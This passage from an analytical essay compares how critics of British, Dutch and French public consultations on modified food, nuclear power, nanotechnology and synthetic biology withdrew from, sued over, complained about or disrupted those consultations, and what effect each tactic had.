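- It did not want to take on the assessment of usefulness and necessity itself. Udo agreed, and considered this a matter for government and business together.

The cabinet therefore accepted the advice on institutions and information more readily than the demand that came closest to the "whether" question. The organisations' withdrawal probably made little difference. Ministers had committed to biotechnology in their policy paper a year earlier, and neither party's speaker mentioned the withdrawal as a reason to change course. The critics might have gained more by staying and citing the panel's answers in support of their own demand, but they could not have known in September what the panel would say, and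 they could still cite its answers afterwards.

### Two resignations in Britain

Critics who had a formal role in running the British dialogue left it. The food regulator, the Food Standards Agency, began preparing the dialogue in 2009 at the request of the Labour government. Britain had already held a national debate on modified crops in 2003, in which most participants were hostile or sceptical. The agency appointed a steering group, chaired by John Curtice, a political scientist known for his work on public opinion, to oversee the dialogue's design and help ensure that it was balanced.

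Helen Wallace, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, resigned from the steering group in late May 2010. She regarded the dialogue as a public relations exercise for the biotechnology industry. Her evidence included emails between the agency and the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represents companies in the field.

Brian Wynne, the group's vice-chair and a Lancaster University professor who studies the public's relationship with science, followed in early June. He thought the agency was attached to a favourable view of modified food and had framed the dialogue too narrowly. A food regulator naturally asks whether a product is safe and properly labelled, but Wynne also wanted to discuss broader questions such as what kind of farming the technology would serve and who would control it.

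The agency rejected the charge of bias, saying it was neither for nor against modified food, and did not abandon the project. In September, before the planned discussions with the public had begun, the science minister, David Willetts, announced that the dialogue would not continue in its existing form. The government would first review the lessons of earlier public dialogues on modified food and other areas of science.

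### Did the resignations stop the dialogue?

The government changed between the start of the dialogue and its cancellation. Labour lost its majority in the election of 6 May 2010, and a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office five days later. Wallace and Wynne resigned within the coalition's first month, so the timing alone does not show whether their resignations or the change of government led to the cancellation.

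The change of government probably mattered. Willetts had not commissioned the dialogue, so he could end it without embarrassment. The coalition was looking for savings across government and moved some of the Food Standards Agency's responsibilities to other departments that summer. The agency had not treated the resignations as a reason to stop the dialogue.

The resignations probably mattered too. Willetts justified ending the dialogue by the need to learn how to hold such dialogues, which was close to what the two who resigned had complained about. If he had only wanted to save money, he could have said so. But a review of past practice is also a convenient way to end a predecessor's project without taking sides on modified food. Most plausibly, the resignations made the dialogue hard to defend, and the new government had no particular wish to defend it. If Labour had stayed in power, the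 agency might well have appointed replacements and carried on.

### Critics inside and outside the process

The dialogues may have ended differently because the critics had different roles in them. A steering group exists partly to assure outsiders that a process is fair. When a member resigns over bias, that assurance weakens, and the sponsor cannot easily find another well-known critic as a replacement. Wynne's departure was especially awkward for the agency because Wynne specialised in public engagement, the kind of exercise it was trying to run. The agency could describe Wallace as a campaigner who disliked modified food, but that response was less convincing against Wynne.

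The Dutch organisations had no such role. They had negotiated with Terlouw's committee over the design but did not sit on it. Their departure embarrassed Terlouw, but the citizens' meetings could go ahead without them.

However, the two processes differed in other ways that could explain the outcome just as well. When the Dutch organisations withdrew, the debate was well under way, parliament was waiting for the result by a fixed deadline, and the cabinet that had ordered the debate was still in office. The British dialogue was still being prepared, and its original sponsor had gone. Stopping it therefore wasted less work and broke fewer promises than stopping the Dutch debate would have.

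The German assessment is also evidence that whether critics are inside or outside a process does not fully explain whether it stops. Environmental groups had a seat and a veto on the committee that made the strategic decisions, yet the organisers held the final conference after the groups walked out. Critics inside a process can probably damage it more by leaving than outside critics can, but whether it stops depends on whether someone with authority still wants it.

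Unlike an organisation's walkout, a resignation from a steering group takes only one or two people, who can speak from direct knowledge of how the sponsor behaved. But they lose their influence over the questions and materials, and anything they approved earlier may count against them. Threatening to resign may therefore achieve more than resigning, particularly before the design is final, when the sponsor can still easily change the questions.

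## Britain 2006–2008: a court case and a boycott over nuclear power

Between 2006 and 2008, opponents of nuclear power fought the British government over two consecutive consultations. Greenpeace challenged the first in court and won, so the government had to consult again. Greenpeace and four other groups pulled out of the second consultation the day before its largest public event, which went ahead without them. Greenpeace also complained about the event to the body that polices market researchers, which ruled in its favour after ministers had already made their decision.

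### One sentence in a white paper

In 2003 Tony Blair's Labour government published a white paper (a formal policy statement) that favoured renewable energy over new nuclear power stations. The government promised "the fullest public consultation" and another white paper before any decision to build new nuclear stations.

The British government announced a review of its energy policy in November 2005. In January 2006 it published a consultation paper and gave the public twelve weeks to reply. Greenpeace was among those that replied. On 11 July 2006 the government declared its support for new nuclear power stations, and Greenpeace asked the High Court to quash the decision.

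English law requires a government to consult only in some circumstances. *Consultation* (Preston, 2008), an Australian judge's review of recent English cases, traced the duty to three sources: a statute, a legitimate expectation, or the authority's own choice to start consulting, which it must then do properly. A legitimate expectation arises when an authority has made a promise or followed a practice, and the courts will hold the authority to it unless there is a good reason not to. The sentence in the white paper was clear enough to count as a promise, though a vaguer commitment might not have been. Later in 2007 two other judges ruled that the government's general code of practice on consultation, which had a foreword by the prime minister, did not amount to a promise to consult.

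Mr Justice Sullivan, who heard the case, wrote that hindsight would show how to improve almost any consultation, and that ministers had a very broad discretion when they consulted the country's whole adult population. He would find the consultation unlawful only if something had gone "clearly and radically wrong". Thornton and Edwards, in *Power hungry*, an analysis for solicitors, call this a high threshold. They add that Sullivan thought the decision itself, as opposed to the procedure, would be difficult to challenge unless there was bad faith or manifest absurdity.

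Sullivan nevertheless ruled against the government on 15 February 2007. He found the 2006 document "manifestly inadequate" as the only consultation on such an important question, though he thought it would have been adequate as an "issues paper", a first survey with a proper consultation to follow. The document contained no proposals and almost nothing on the cost of new stations or the disposal of their waste, although the 2003 white paper had named these as the two critical issues. It also misrepresented what the government's advisory committee on radioactive waste thought about waste from new stations.

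The missing information came out only after the consultation had closed. According to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), the waste committee published its draft report two weeks after the deadline. The government's cost-benefit analysis was also late. In the passage that Preston reproduces, Sullivan held that "elementary fairness" required ministers to let people respond to this material before deciding in principle. The government had therefore acted unfairly and broken its promise.

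Sullivan also cited the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions that the United Kingdom had ratified. He wrote that the treaty meant consultation on environmental policy was no longer a privilege that ministers could grant or withhold at will. Thornton and Edwards inferred that the government might have a duty to consult on environmental policy even when it had not promised to.

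Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* records that the judge granted a declaration rather than quashing the decision. A declaration states that a decision was unlawful but does not itself cancel it. Even so, The Independent's *PM's nuclear power consultation was a sham, court rules* reported that the trade secretary, Alistair Darling, conceded that he would have to start a new round of consultation.

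Blair said that the judgment "won't affect the policy at all", according to Greenpeace's *Government nuclear consultation reaches submission deadline* (2007). He may well have been right, because Sullivan had ruled only on the procedure, and a proper consultation could still end in the same decision. But the remark gave opponents a reason to distrust the next consultation before it began.

### The second consultation and the withdrawal

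The new consultation ran from May to 10 October 2007. The government asked whether it should allow private companies to build new nuclear stations, and gave its "preliminary view" that this would be in the public interest. The organisers of the German and Dutch processes on modified crops and food had not directly asked whether to allow those products. In Britain, the dispute was over whether ministers had already decided.

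The preliminary view is weak evidence that ministers had already decided. Sullivan had criticised the first paper for containing no proposals, and a government that puts forward a proposal will usually favour it. A statement by Gordon Brown, who succeeded Blair as prime minister in June, is better evidence. In early July he told parliament, "We have made the decision to continue with nuclear power." Greenpeace's *PM sabotages public nuclear consultation in first week in power* (2007) announced a legal letter demanding that he withdraw the decision. Brown qualified his words a week later, according to The Guardian's *New nuclear row as green groups pull out* (2007).

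The Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform (BERR) hired a market research company, Opinion Leader Research, to run the consultation's meetings. Deborah Mattinson, who led the company, was also Brown's personal pollster. In July the company and officials met campaign groups, trade unions, renewable energy firms and the nuclear industry to discuss a briefing pack. Greenpeace thought the pack was full of pro-nuclear opinion presented as fact.

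On Friday 7 September, a day before the public meetings, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, WWF and the lobbying coalition Green Alliance announced that they were leaving the consultation. Electrical Review's *Green groups pull out of Brown’s nuclear consultation* reports that the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) had also left. The press called this a boycott, but it was more precisely a walkout, because the groups had taken part until then and supplied evidence for the meetings.

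The groups gave their reasons in a joint document. They argued that Brown's remark showed ministers had made up their minds, and they called the consultation a "public relations stitch-up". They said the material for the public did not properly cover the cost of nuclear power, its waste or how little it would do to cut emissions. They also thought the process was rushed. The Sustainable Development Commission, the government's own advisers, had recommended allowing nine months and suggested an inquiry at which participants could cross-examine experts.

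John Hutton, the business secretary, replied that the government might still change its view. "I think it is organisations like Greenpeace that have got a closed mind," he said, as quoted in *Green groups boycott ‘farcical’ nuclear debate*. He added that they wanted only one outcome from the consultation. Hutton was probably right about Greenpeace, which had called the policy environmentally, financially and scientifically flawed. But the law requires only the authority running a consultation to keep an open mind, not the people who respond to it.

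### Nine meetings and their votes

On Saturday 8 September the company held one-day meetings in nine cities, including London, Belfast, Cardiff and Edinburgh. It had recruited people to match the make-up of the population. The government expected about 1,100, and 949 took part.

Participants sat in groups at tables, watched slides and a short film, and received ten handouts. They answered questions with hand-held voting pads, and the organisers showed the totals in the room. Greenpeace (2007) listed the questions in its later complaint. On the benefits of nuclear power, participants agreed or disagreed with statements, such as that it "could make an important contribution" to cutting carbon dioxide emissions. On the risks, they answered questions of degree, such as how concerned they were about new waste and how satisfied they were with the government's plans for it. The main question was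 whether, "in the context of tackling climate change and ensuring energy security", it would be in the public interest to give companies the option of investing in new stations.

Early reports put support at 46%, as in The Ecologist's *'Sham' consultation records 46 per cent in favour of nuclear power* (2007). The later figures in World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* were 44% in favour, 37% against and 18% neither. On the supporting statements, 60% agreed that nuclear power could play an important role in cutting emissions and 63% that it could help secure energy supplies. People also voted on some questions both before and after the discussion, and became slightly less worried:

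| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about safety and security | 61% | 53% |
| Very or quite concerned about safety and security | 87% | 83% |
| Not concerned about safety and security | 11% | 17% |
| Very concerned about new nuclear waste | 69% | 60% |
| Very or quite concerned about new nuclear waste | 90% | 90% |
| Not concerned about new nuclear waste | 8% | 10% |

The government led by seven points on these figures but had no majority. Nine in ten participants were still worried about waste when the day ended. A fifth had arrived unaware that Britain already generated electricity from nuclear power. The fall in concern could therefore be due to ordinary learning or, equally, to slanted handouts, and the votes cannot show which.

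The wording of the main question probably helped the government. openDemocracy's *Problems with the nuclear consultation* (2007) pointed to earlier research that found some public support for new nuclear power when researchers framed it as a partial response to climate change. The consultation question framed it the same way. People who accepted that climate change was urgent but thought insulation or wind power would do more about it could express this only by voting against the option.

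On 10 January 2008 the government published its white paper and invited energy companies to propose new nuclear stations, as BERR announced in *UK Government invites new Nuclear Power into the energy mix* (2008).

### A breach of rule B14

Greenpeace had first complained about Opinion Leader Research a week after the withdrawal, and followed with a 33-page complaint on 10 October 2007. The Market Research Standards Board enforces the code of conduct of the Market Research Society, the industry's professional body. Rule B14 of the code requires researchers to take reasonable steps to avoid leading respondents towards a particular answer.

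The complaint mixed strong points with weak ones, and the stronger ones included factual claims that others could check. According to Greenpeace, one document given to participants described nuclear power as "substantially cheaper than wind generation", when the government's own 2003 figures showed the opposite. Another handout presented it as a fact that ministers had to decide that year. The Sustainable Development Commission had estimated that replacing Britain's existing nuclear stations would cut carbon dioxide emissions by only 4% from their 1990 level. MrWeb reported Greenpeace's claim that the organisers had buried this figure at the back of a mass of information.

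Criticism of the voting procedure was also reasonable. People saw the totals during the session, so early votes could influence later ones. Greenpeace also said the written guidance for the meetings presented the votes as a sign of opinion in the room and did not clearly state that the results would be used publicly. Greenpeace acknowledged that facilitators might have told people about the public use in person.

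Greenpeace's other points were weaker. It objected that the handouts used green for both nuclear and renewable energy. It had asked to see the film and been refused, so it relied on a participant in Newcastle who remembered "doom ridden music" behind the alternative views and calm music behind the government's. Greenpeace did not mention that some of the wording might have worked in its favour, since asking people how concerned they are about nuclear waste suggests that they should be concerned.

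The Board ruled in October 2008 that some of the information was inaccurate, misleading or imbalanced, which created "a material risk of respondents being led towards a particular answer". Greenpeace's *Official ruling* (2008) quotes the Board as saying that it did not consider this "a minor or trivial breach" and that government officials had reviewed drafts of the materials. The finding of a risk does not show that the materials changed anyone's vote.

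Opinion Leader Research rejected the ruling. Its chief executive, Viki Cooke, said the Society was not "competent to assess these new forms of deliberative engagement", according to Daily Research News' *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008). The Board acknowledged that the Society had no guidelines for this kind of research. The lack of guidelines excuses an unusual mixture of discussion and voting, but not wrong information about the price of wind power, which would also mislead respondents in an ordinary survey.

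The government refused to reopen its decision. The new Department of Energy and Climate Change pointed out that the Board had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints. In a statement reported in Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*, the department called the meetings "only one component of a wider massive consultation". John Sauven, Greenpeace's director, replied that this made sense only "if you think the public is a small part of a public consultation".

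The department was right that the citizens' meetings were only one part of the consultation, which also included written responses and regional meetings with organisations. But the citizens' meetings were the government's best evidence of what the public at large thought, because the company had recruited the 949 participants to resemble the population, while anyone could send in a written response. If the decision would have stood without these meetings, they had little influence on it, which is roughly what the groups had alleged when they left.

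### Whether the absence unbalanced the material

A boycott can cause the imbalance that its supporters complain about, as happened with the Sydney jury on drink containers. The British groups may also have weakened their own case by leaving.

The groups' departure almost certainly did not affect the printed material. They left the day before the meetings, after the company had prepared its slides and handouts. They had supplied their arguments and criticised the briefing pack in July. A company spokesperson told The Guardian that some of the information came from Greenpeace and other environmental groups, but also that "the government has decided what information is given to people". Ministers and the company were therefore responsible for the balance of the handouts.

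The objection is stronger when applied to what happened afterwards. Neil Crumpton of Friends of the Earth complained that the group was "never able to put our side of the case across". His complaint would have been stronger if Friends of the Earth had stayed and asked for a speaker in each city. There is no sign that the organisers had offered one, and such a late request might well have failed, but a refusal would have given the groups useful evidence. The written consultation also stayed open for another month. Leaving that part early could only remove arguments from the record, although ministers must have known Greenpeace's arguments well.

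### Court case, withdrawal and complaint compared

Only the court case forced the government to do anything. Sullivan had authority over ministers, and Greenpeace could hold them to the 2003 promise. Greenpeace had taken part in the 2006 consultation and could still sue over how the government had run it, so the lawsuit did not depend on a boycott.

But the victory was narrow. The government could fix the faults Sullivan had found by publishing a proposal and more information, and then reach the same conclusion. It did so eighteen months after its first announcement. A ruling on procedure could probably achieve no more than a delay, unless the new consultation changed ministers' minds or costs rose in the meantime.

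The groups threatened to sue again when they withdrew. According to Greenpeace's *Industry insiders attack government's second nuclear consultation* (2008), academics and former government advisers argued in January 2008 that Blair and Brown had repeatedly prejudged the outcome and left the consultation "vulnerable to legal challenge". Greenpeace said it had ruled nothing out, but in October 2008 the only court victory it could cite was still the one from 2007. A second case would have been harder to win because the government had now stated a proposal and argued for it, and misleading handouts at one day of meetings might not have met Sullivan's test.

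The withdrawal had no comparable force. The company had recruited the citizens individually, so the meetings could go ahead without the groups, and a day's notice left ministers no time to change the handouts, even if they had wanted to. The withdrawal did get the groups' criticisms into the newspapers on the morning before the vote. The groups might have achieved more by threatening to leave in July, while officials were still reviewing drafts. They would answer that they had asked for impartial information all along and that ministers had ignored them.

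The complaint produced the most independent support for the groups' claims about the materials, and the groups could have made it without leaving the consultation. But the Board could discipline only the company, and it ruled thirteen months after the first complaint and nine months after the decision. Greenpeace suspected that the department had influenced the timing, because the French company EDF was negotiating to buy the nuclear operator British Energy. The department refused to release its correspondence, and Greenpeace produced no evidence of pressure.

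The comparison is not controlled, because Greenpeace used the court against a poor consultation and the other two tools against a better one, so litigation had the easier target. No one measured whether the dispute reduced public trust, although Paul Dorfman, who edited the academics' report, warned that poor consultation could do so. The complaint may have influenced later practice more than it influenced nuclear policy. The day after the ruling, Cooke still rejected it but told Research Live that work had begun on a code of conduct for deliberative meetings.

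## France 2009–2010: protesters shut down the nanotechnology debate

Two years after British groups left the nuclear consultation but let its public meetings go ahead, French opponents of nanotechnology tried to stop a national debate altogether. Nanotechnology involves making and using materials and devices about 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in size. The CNDP planned seventeen public meetings between October 2009 and February 2010. Opponents blocked several of them, and by the end the organisers admitted only people who had registered and shown identification.

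### Grenoble before the national debate

The conflict began in Grenoble, a centre of physics and electronics research in the French Alps. Between 2002 and 2005 the city, the regional authorities and the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, put 193 million euros into Minatec, a large complex for nanotechnology research. *From Nano Backlash to Public Indifference* (Bensaude-Vincent, 2021) reports that they held no debate before the main decisions. Bensaude-Vincent was not neutral, having been president from 2007 to 2013 of Vivagora, an association that organised public debates on new technologies.

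The best-known opponents were Pièces et Main d'œuvre (PMO), a handful of anonymous writers in Grenoble who had campaigned against nanotechnology since January 2003. They saw nanotechnology as a programme for controlling nature and people, which a small circle of officials, scientists and companies had imposed on everyone else, and this concerned them more than toxic particles did. The sociologist Brice Laurent, who studied the group and also worked with Vivagora, describes in *Democratic Experiments* (2017) a chart in which PMO mapped the ties among Grenoble's politicians, companies and research managers. The mayor, for instance, was a former CEA engineer. In June 2006 about a thousand people marched against Minatec's official opening.

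*Les publics grenoblois peuvent-ils participer ?* (Lerosier, 2015) traces local politicians' earlier attempts to consult residents, which had little success. In 2004 the association of Grenoble's municipalities asked a group of social scientists how to involve citizens in such choices. They recommended a citizens' conference whose results councillors would promise to take into account. The councillors found the conference too radical. Two of the researchers concluded that the councillors would have accepted a discussion of general issues, but not of the basic decisions. Local authorities instead backed a yearly forum, where the audience of about 300 had little chance to speak, and paid Vivagora to run six debates in 2006. No decision depended on either. PMO turned down Vivagora's invitation and called the debates a parody.

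PMO's refusal was therefore based partly on experience. But some local groups were already calling the first forum "une mascarade" (a sham) in May 2005, before it took place, according to Noisette's *Encore de vrais faux débats publics* (2005).

### Seven ministries ask for a debate

The national debate came out of the Grenelle de l'environnement, a negotiation on environmental policy that the French government began in 2007 with companies, unions and environmental groups. Its health working group proposed a debate on controlling the possible risks of nanomaterials, according to *La France va débattre des nanotechnologies*, an article in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. In February 2009 seven ministries asked the CNDP to organise the debate. Techniques de l'Ingénieur lists them as ecology, industry, labour, agriculture, research, defence and health.

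The CNDP mostly debates projects such as motorways and railway lines, which have a location, a developer and neighbours. Nanotechnology had none of these, and even the ministries found it hard to describe in a joint file. The research ministry stressed its importance for French science, while the health ministry doubted that the usual weighing of risks against benefits would work. A special commission led by Jean Bergougnoux, a former head of the electricity company EDF, ran the debate. It based the meetings' themes on local industry and research, such as cosmetics in Orléans and textiles in Lille.

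On 28 November 2009 PMO announced that it would not take part in the Grenoble meeting. It gave its reasons in a pamphlet, Pièces et Main d'œuvre's *Débat bidon dans un bunker* ("Sham debate in a bunker"):

- The debate came three years after Minatec had opened.
- The commission had drawn up 147 likely questions in advance and excluded some topics, including synthetic biology and transhumanism.
- Its communications agency sent invitations to laboratories and universities, but residents saw no posters and received no leaflets.
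- In a film shown at the meetings, the ecology minister, Jean-Louis Borloo, said that the question was not whether to be for or against.
- Nobody could manage nanotechnology with rules at the margins, and taking part would only help to make it acceptable.

The CNDP later conceded much of the first point. In its *Rapport d'activité 2009 ⁄ 2010* (2010), its president, Philippe Deslandes, wrote that the state had already made some decisions, such as creating Minatec and launching Nano-Innov, a national research plan, so the question of whether to develop nanotechnology seemed out of date or already settled. Participants often discussed whether particular applications were useful or frivolous, but they did not really question the overall purpose. Deslandes called that kind of questioning the very essence of a public debate.

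The list of questions is weaker evidence. An organiser can reasonably prepare answers, and although the themes made it harder to pursue other matters at length, people still raised them. At the meeting on cosmetics in Orléans, some participants asked about privacy and others questioned the value of the whole French programme. Some contributors to the debate asked for a moratorium.

No procedural change could have met the last objection. PMO wrote that it would continue its opposition even if it stood alone. An earlier debate on a broader question might have satisfied other critics, but probably not PMO.

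### From open halls to a basement in Paris

The first meeting took place in Strasbourg on 15 October 2009. Some of the early meetings passed quietly. In Orléans the president of the French cosmetology society told the audience that the sun was much more dangerous than nanoparticles, and people discussed labels and safety tests. In November opponents cut the Lille meeting short.

The organisers then tightened security. At Besançon, guards checked people three times on their way in, and the organisers asked participants to sign a promise not to disturb the debate. PMO criticised these measures in its pamphlet, writing that the CNDP claimed to put the general public at the centre of its mission but was now setting up an "anti-public" system. PMO expected police and extra guards at the next meeting, in Grenoble on 1 December, and mocked the idea of inviting people to speak freely in a bunker.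 Opponents interrupted that meeting within minutes, and it could not go ahead.

PMO had announced a boycott, but protesters disrupted the debate, and it is unclear how far PMO organised this. Bensaude-Vincent attributes the disturbances to PMO activists. The magazine Chemistry World wrote more cautiously that PMO at least seemed to be encouraging the disturbances through its websites. The group declined to comment.

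When protesters blocked a meeting, the commission moved the invited speakers and officials to another room and webcast their discussion to the public, who could send in questions. In some cities, part of the audience stayed in the hall and watched on a large screen. They felt they should have priority over internet users because they had made the effort to come. Opponents began calling the arrangement a "public debate without a public", and the press often repeated the criticism.

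Protesters also blocked the meetings in Rennes and Lyon in January 2010. In Marseille later that month they clapped, whistled, shouted and threw paper balls. One banner called nanotechnology totalitarian. The organisers tried for more than half an hour to hold a discussion before withdrawing to a private room. They had refused entry to protesters they recognised from Lyon. According to CosmeticsDesign's *France's public nano-debate suffers from continued protests* (2010), this led others in the building to ask how public the debate was. On 26 January the organisers closed the Orsay meeting to the public from the start because someone had vandalised the hall.

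On 3 February the CNDP cancelled the last three open meetings, in Montpellier, Nantes and Paris, and replaced them with small sessions in Paris. Laurent attended one on ethics and governance. He had to register online, give a mobile phone number and wait at a metro station half an hour before the start, where a woman handed him a map. Behind an unmarked door, two men checked his identity and sent him down to a basement. The others in his discussion group were the CNDP's president, an agriculture ministry official, and representatives of an environmental organisation and a consumer organisation. A television crew filmed the group to show that the debate was taking place.

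The closing session on 23 February was also by invitation, with identity checks. Opponents called it a "private public meeting" and held their own in Paris that evening, which, unlike the official one, was open to anyone. In their invitation, Pièces et Main d'œuvre's *A Paris le 23 février 2010, La CNDP annule son pseudo-débat* (2010), they boasted that they had no communications agency, no police and no budget of two and a half million euros. The announced subject was why and how to oppose "technological tyranny", so the meeting was hardly a full counter-consultation.

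### Why the security measures backfired

The CNDP had few options. A few dozen people could silence everyone else at an open meeting, but screening the audience meant giving up the openness that was supposed to distinguish the CNDP's debates. Each new measure let somebody speak but made the protesters' original complaint more plausible to people who had not shared it.

PMO had rejected the debate before any guards appeared, so the security measures cannot explain its refusal. The measures mattered more for moderate groups. Vivagora had supported a public debate but then criticised the decision to hold it behind closed doors. The French Greens had welcomed the debate in October and promised to attend all seventeen meetings, but by 19 January their Rhône branch was calling it a public masquerade.

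Friends of the Earth walked out on 13 January, after eleven meetings. Marie-Christine Gamberini told Chemistry World that the group left because the organisers were not asking the important questions, about toxic particles, surveillance and military uses. The panel in Marseille a few days later included three people with a defence background and one toxicologist, so the complaint was at least partly wrong. The closed rooms may also have influenced the decision, but Gamberini did not cite them.

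Laurent argues that the conflict was about more than security. He uses the term "technologies of democracy" for procedures, such as the CNDP's debates, that experts develop and then apply to one subject after another. The CNDP assumed that it could separate its procedure from nanotechnology. PMO, however, regarded the debate as the part of the nanotechnology programme that would win public support, so it opposed the debate for the same reasons as it opposed the laboratories.

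Catherine Larrieu of the ecology ministry later gave PMO's view some support. She said the debate was also meant to help companies choose directions for research, so that nobody spent ten years on a product only to see it banned or boycotted. A government with this aim can still listen to objections, but the debate was clearly connected to industrial policy.

Laurent also describes the debate as an experiment that the French state performed on itself. Seven ministries had to present a common position on a subject that nobody had defined. Food companies said they "didn't do nano", and officials contradicted them. The organisers wanted people with a stake in particular products, but most of those who came wanted either to learn what nanotechnology was or to stop the meeting. The protesters were among the few who had followed the subject for years.

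Officials objected that PMO was unrepresentative and would not name its members. Laurent answers that the group never claimed to represent anyone. Its members presented themselves as "simple citizens" who had carried out an inquiry, and asked readers to judge them on their texts. That is a fair defence of the pamphlets, because an argument can be sound however few people hold it, but a poor defence of blocking a meeting, which kept the people in the hall from speaking. Marc Sentis, a laboratory director on the Marseille panel, understood the suspicion that everything had already been decided. He remembered seeing no chance to debate nuclear power when he was a student, but thought that people who refused to debate had little chance of changing anything.

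### Three verdicts on 3,216 participants

The organisers hoped that 10,000 to 12,000 people would attend the meetings (some reports say up to 15,000), but they counted 3,216. They also received 51 position papers from organisations, and Bensaude-Vincent mentions 263 online comments.

The protests do not fully explain the low turnout, because attendance was already poor before the worst disruption. PMO calculated from the official reports that the first seven meetings had drawn 200 to 300 people each. At that rate, seventeen undisturbed meetings would have drawn about 4,250 people, less than half of the lower target. Deslandes thought the breadth of the subject had put people off, and that those who came knew little about it and wanted information more than a debate.

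Counts of the blocked meetings also differ. Chemistry World reported that nine of the first thirteen meetings had been held successfully. Bensaude-Vincent counts cancellations in five cities, and PMO claimed that the CNDP had cancelled half of the seventeen meetings. The count depends partly on whether a meeting that continued by webcast is considered to have taken place.

The CNDP concluded that the debate had taken place. Deslandes said so ("le débat a eu lieu") when the commission presented its findings on 13 April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La balle dans le camp de l'État* (2010). He congratulated the commission on having let democracy have the last word. He and Bergougnoux argued that the debate had made a little-known subject public and collected a wide range of opinions.

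Two months earlier, *Révélations* (2010), by Pièces et Main d'œuvre (PMO), had called the debate a fiasco and noted that the CNDP had raised its budget by half to reach about a quarter of its target. It ridiculed the environmental groups that had taken part, and asked readers whether they could remember anything these groups had contributed. PMO claimed victory over the debate, but wrote that nanotechnology had continued to advance in the meantime.

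France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental associations, took part in the debate and was fairly satisfied with it. It was wary of nanotechnology, and since 2006 it had demanded a moratorium on its use in consumer products that come into direct contact with the body, other than medicines. The federation's national secretary, José Cambou, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the debate had given everyone access to a mass of information, despite the disturbances, and that nanotechnology had become a subject for ordinary people and the mainstream media.

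The three verdicts hardly contradict each other, because each was based on a different standard. The CNDP and Cambou could cite 1,175 media items, about half of which dealt with the substance. Much of the rest was presumably about the conflict, so the protesters helped produce the publicity that the CNDP counted as a success. But the debate cost 3.5 million euros and was supposed to inform the government's decisions, so publicity was a modest result.

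### A register that was already in the law

The commission's findings were mostly about risk. The public was surprised to learn that more than a thousand products containing manufactured nanoparticles were on sale, and that toxicity research received only 3% of nanotechnology budgets. People wanted traceability, labels and more toxicology, and organised groups wanted a say in how the state governed the technology. PMO had predicted in February that the report would recommend labels and tolerated levels of contamination, which it regarded as a way of managing people's acceptance. It was largely right about the report's direction.

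Before the national debate, a citizens' conference on nanotechnology had reached similar conclusions without being disrupted. It was commissioned by the regional council of Île-de-France, the area around Paris. Its fifteen members considered the technology economically inescapable but wanted strict regulation and an assessment of the risks from nanoparticles. This suggests that the disruption of the national debate did little to change what participants asked for. The conference was not necessarily more open, however. Its facilitator told Laurent that one member had been "far too critical", because he questioned the need for nanotechnology at all, and that it took skill to contain him.

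The seven ministries took eighteen months to respond to the debate, whereas a developer has three months to announce its plans after a debate on a construction project. On 27 October 2011 they promised more research on toxicity, better information for the public, a role for various groups in governance and a compulsory declaration of nanomaterials. Françoise Lavarde of the ecology ministry explained the commitments in *Le gouvernement s'engage* (Le Quotidien du Médecin). They included almost no new money apart from research grants. Inf'OGM, a news service critical of genetically modified crops, pointed out that the government had ruled out a moratorium while it carried out the commitments. Bensaude-Vincent writes that two promised websites, one for permanent dialogue and one for information, never appeared.

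The declaration requirement was the most concrete result. Decree 2012-232 of 17 February 2012 set out how manufacturers, importers and distributors must report each year on the substances they handle in nanoparticle form. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*, more than 930 of them had filed 3,409 declarations for 2012 by June 2013, covering 500,000 tonnes. Laurent notes that France was the first country to require such reporting.

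But the debate did not produce the register. On 24 February 2010, the day after the closing session, the deputy Sophie Delong told parliament that the second Grenelle bill already provided for a compulsory inventory. Chantal Jouanno, the state secretary for ecology, confirmed the plan, but said in the same answer that it was too early to draw conclusions from the debate (Assemblée nationale, *Question au Gouvernement n° 2041*). She blamed "quelques énergumènes" (a few fanatics) for the disruption and referred to the "bit" of debate that had taken place. The bill became law on 12 July 2010. In August the government described the duty to declare as part of the two Grenelle laws and promised that its response to the debate would add to them (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 79816*). Parliament had passed the first of these laws in August 2009, two months before the Strasbourg meeting.

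The demand for traceability may have made it harder for ministers to delay or weaken the decree, but there is no direct evidence that it did. There is even less reason to credit the protests of 2009–2010 with influencing the decree, since PMO did not want a register and no minister cited the disruption as a reason for one. PMO's earlier campaign might have mattered more. Bensaude-Vincent believes that the incidents at Minatec's opening in 2006 led the government to decide on a national debate, and they may also have put nanotechnology on the Grenelle's agenda.

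The effects on procedure are clearer. Deslandes recommended narrower subjects, an information campaign beforehand and debates held while other options were still possible. The CNDP began experimenting with chats and blogs, and it again moved a debate online after opponents blocked the meeting at Bure in 2013. Bensaude-Vincent thinks the affair also did lasting harm by making nanotechnology taboo for people who wanted citizens to have a say in technological choices.

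### The synthetic biology forum of 2013

The state soon tried again with synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological functions, for instance in bacteria that clean up pollution. The research ministry wanted an early, calm discussion, and the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (CNAM), a public college in Paris, hosted a forum. The first session, on 25 April 2013, was to be a discussion of whether synthetic biology exists.

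The sociologist Morgan Meyer was in the audience and describes the evening in the Centre de sociologie de l'innovation's *Debating synthetic biology*. About fifteen people in monkey masks interrupted the session a few minutes after it started. They held a large banner in front of the two coordinators, put up stickers, chanted and told people to go home. They blocked the session for about an hour and a half, until a group of high-school pupils intervened and the discussion resumed for about forty minutes. Meyer later learned that the protesters belonged to PMO.

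Meyer interprets the clash by distinguishing divisible from indivisible conflicts. In a divisible conflict the sides can compromise, for example by agreeing to a stricter limit in exchange for a licence, while in an indivisible one no compromise is acceptable. The forum's organisers treated synthetic biology as a divisible matter, but PMO stated in its leaflet that it had no questions to ask and did not accept the technology. A better discussion format would do little to address that kind of objection.

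The distinction also helps identify critics whom organisers can still reach. The Fondation Sciences Citoyennes, which campaigns for public influence over research, stayed in the forum but set conditions. It complained that nobody had explained how the recommendations would affect policy, and that only researchers had been invited to speak at the first session. The organisers could have fixed both problems without satisfying PMO.

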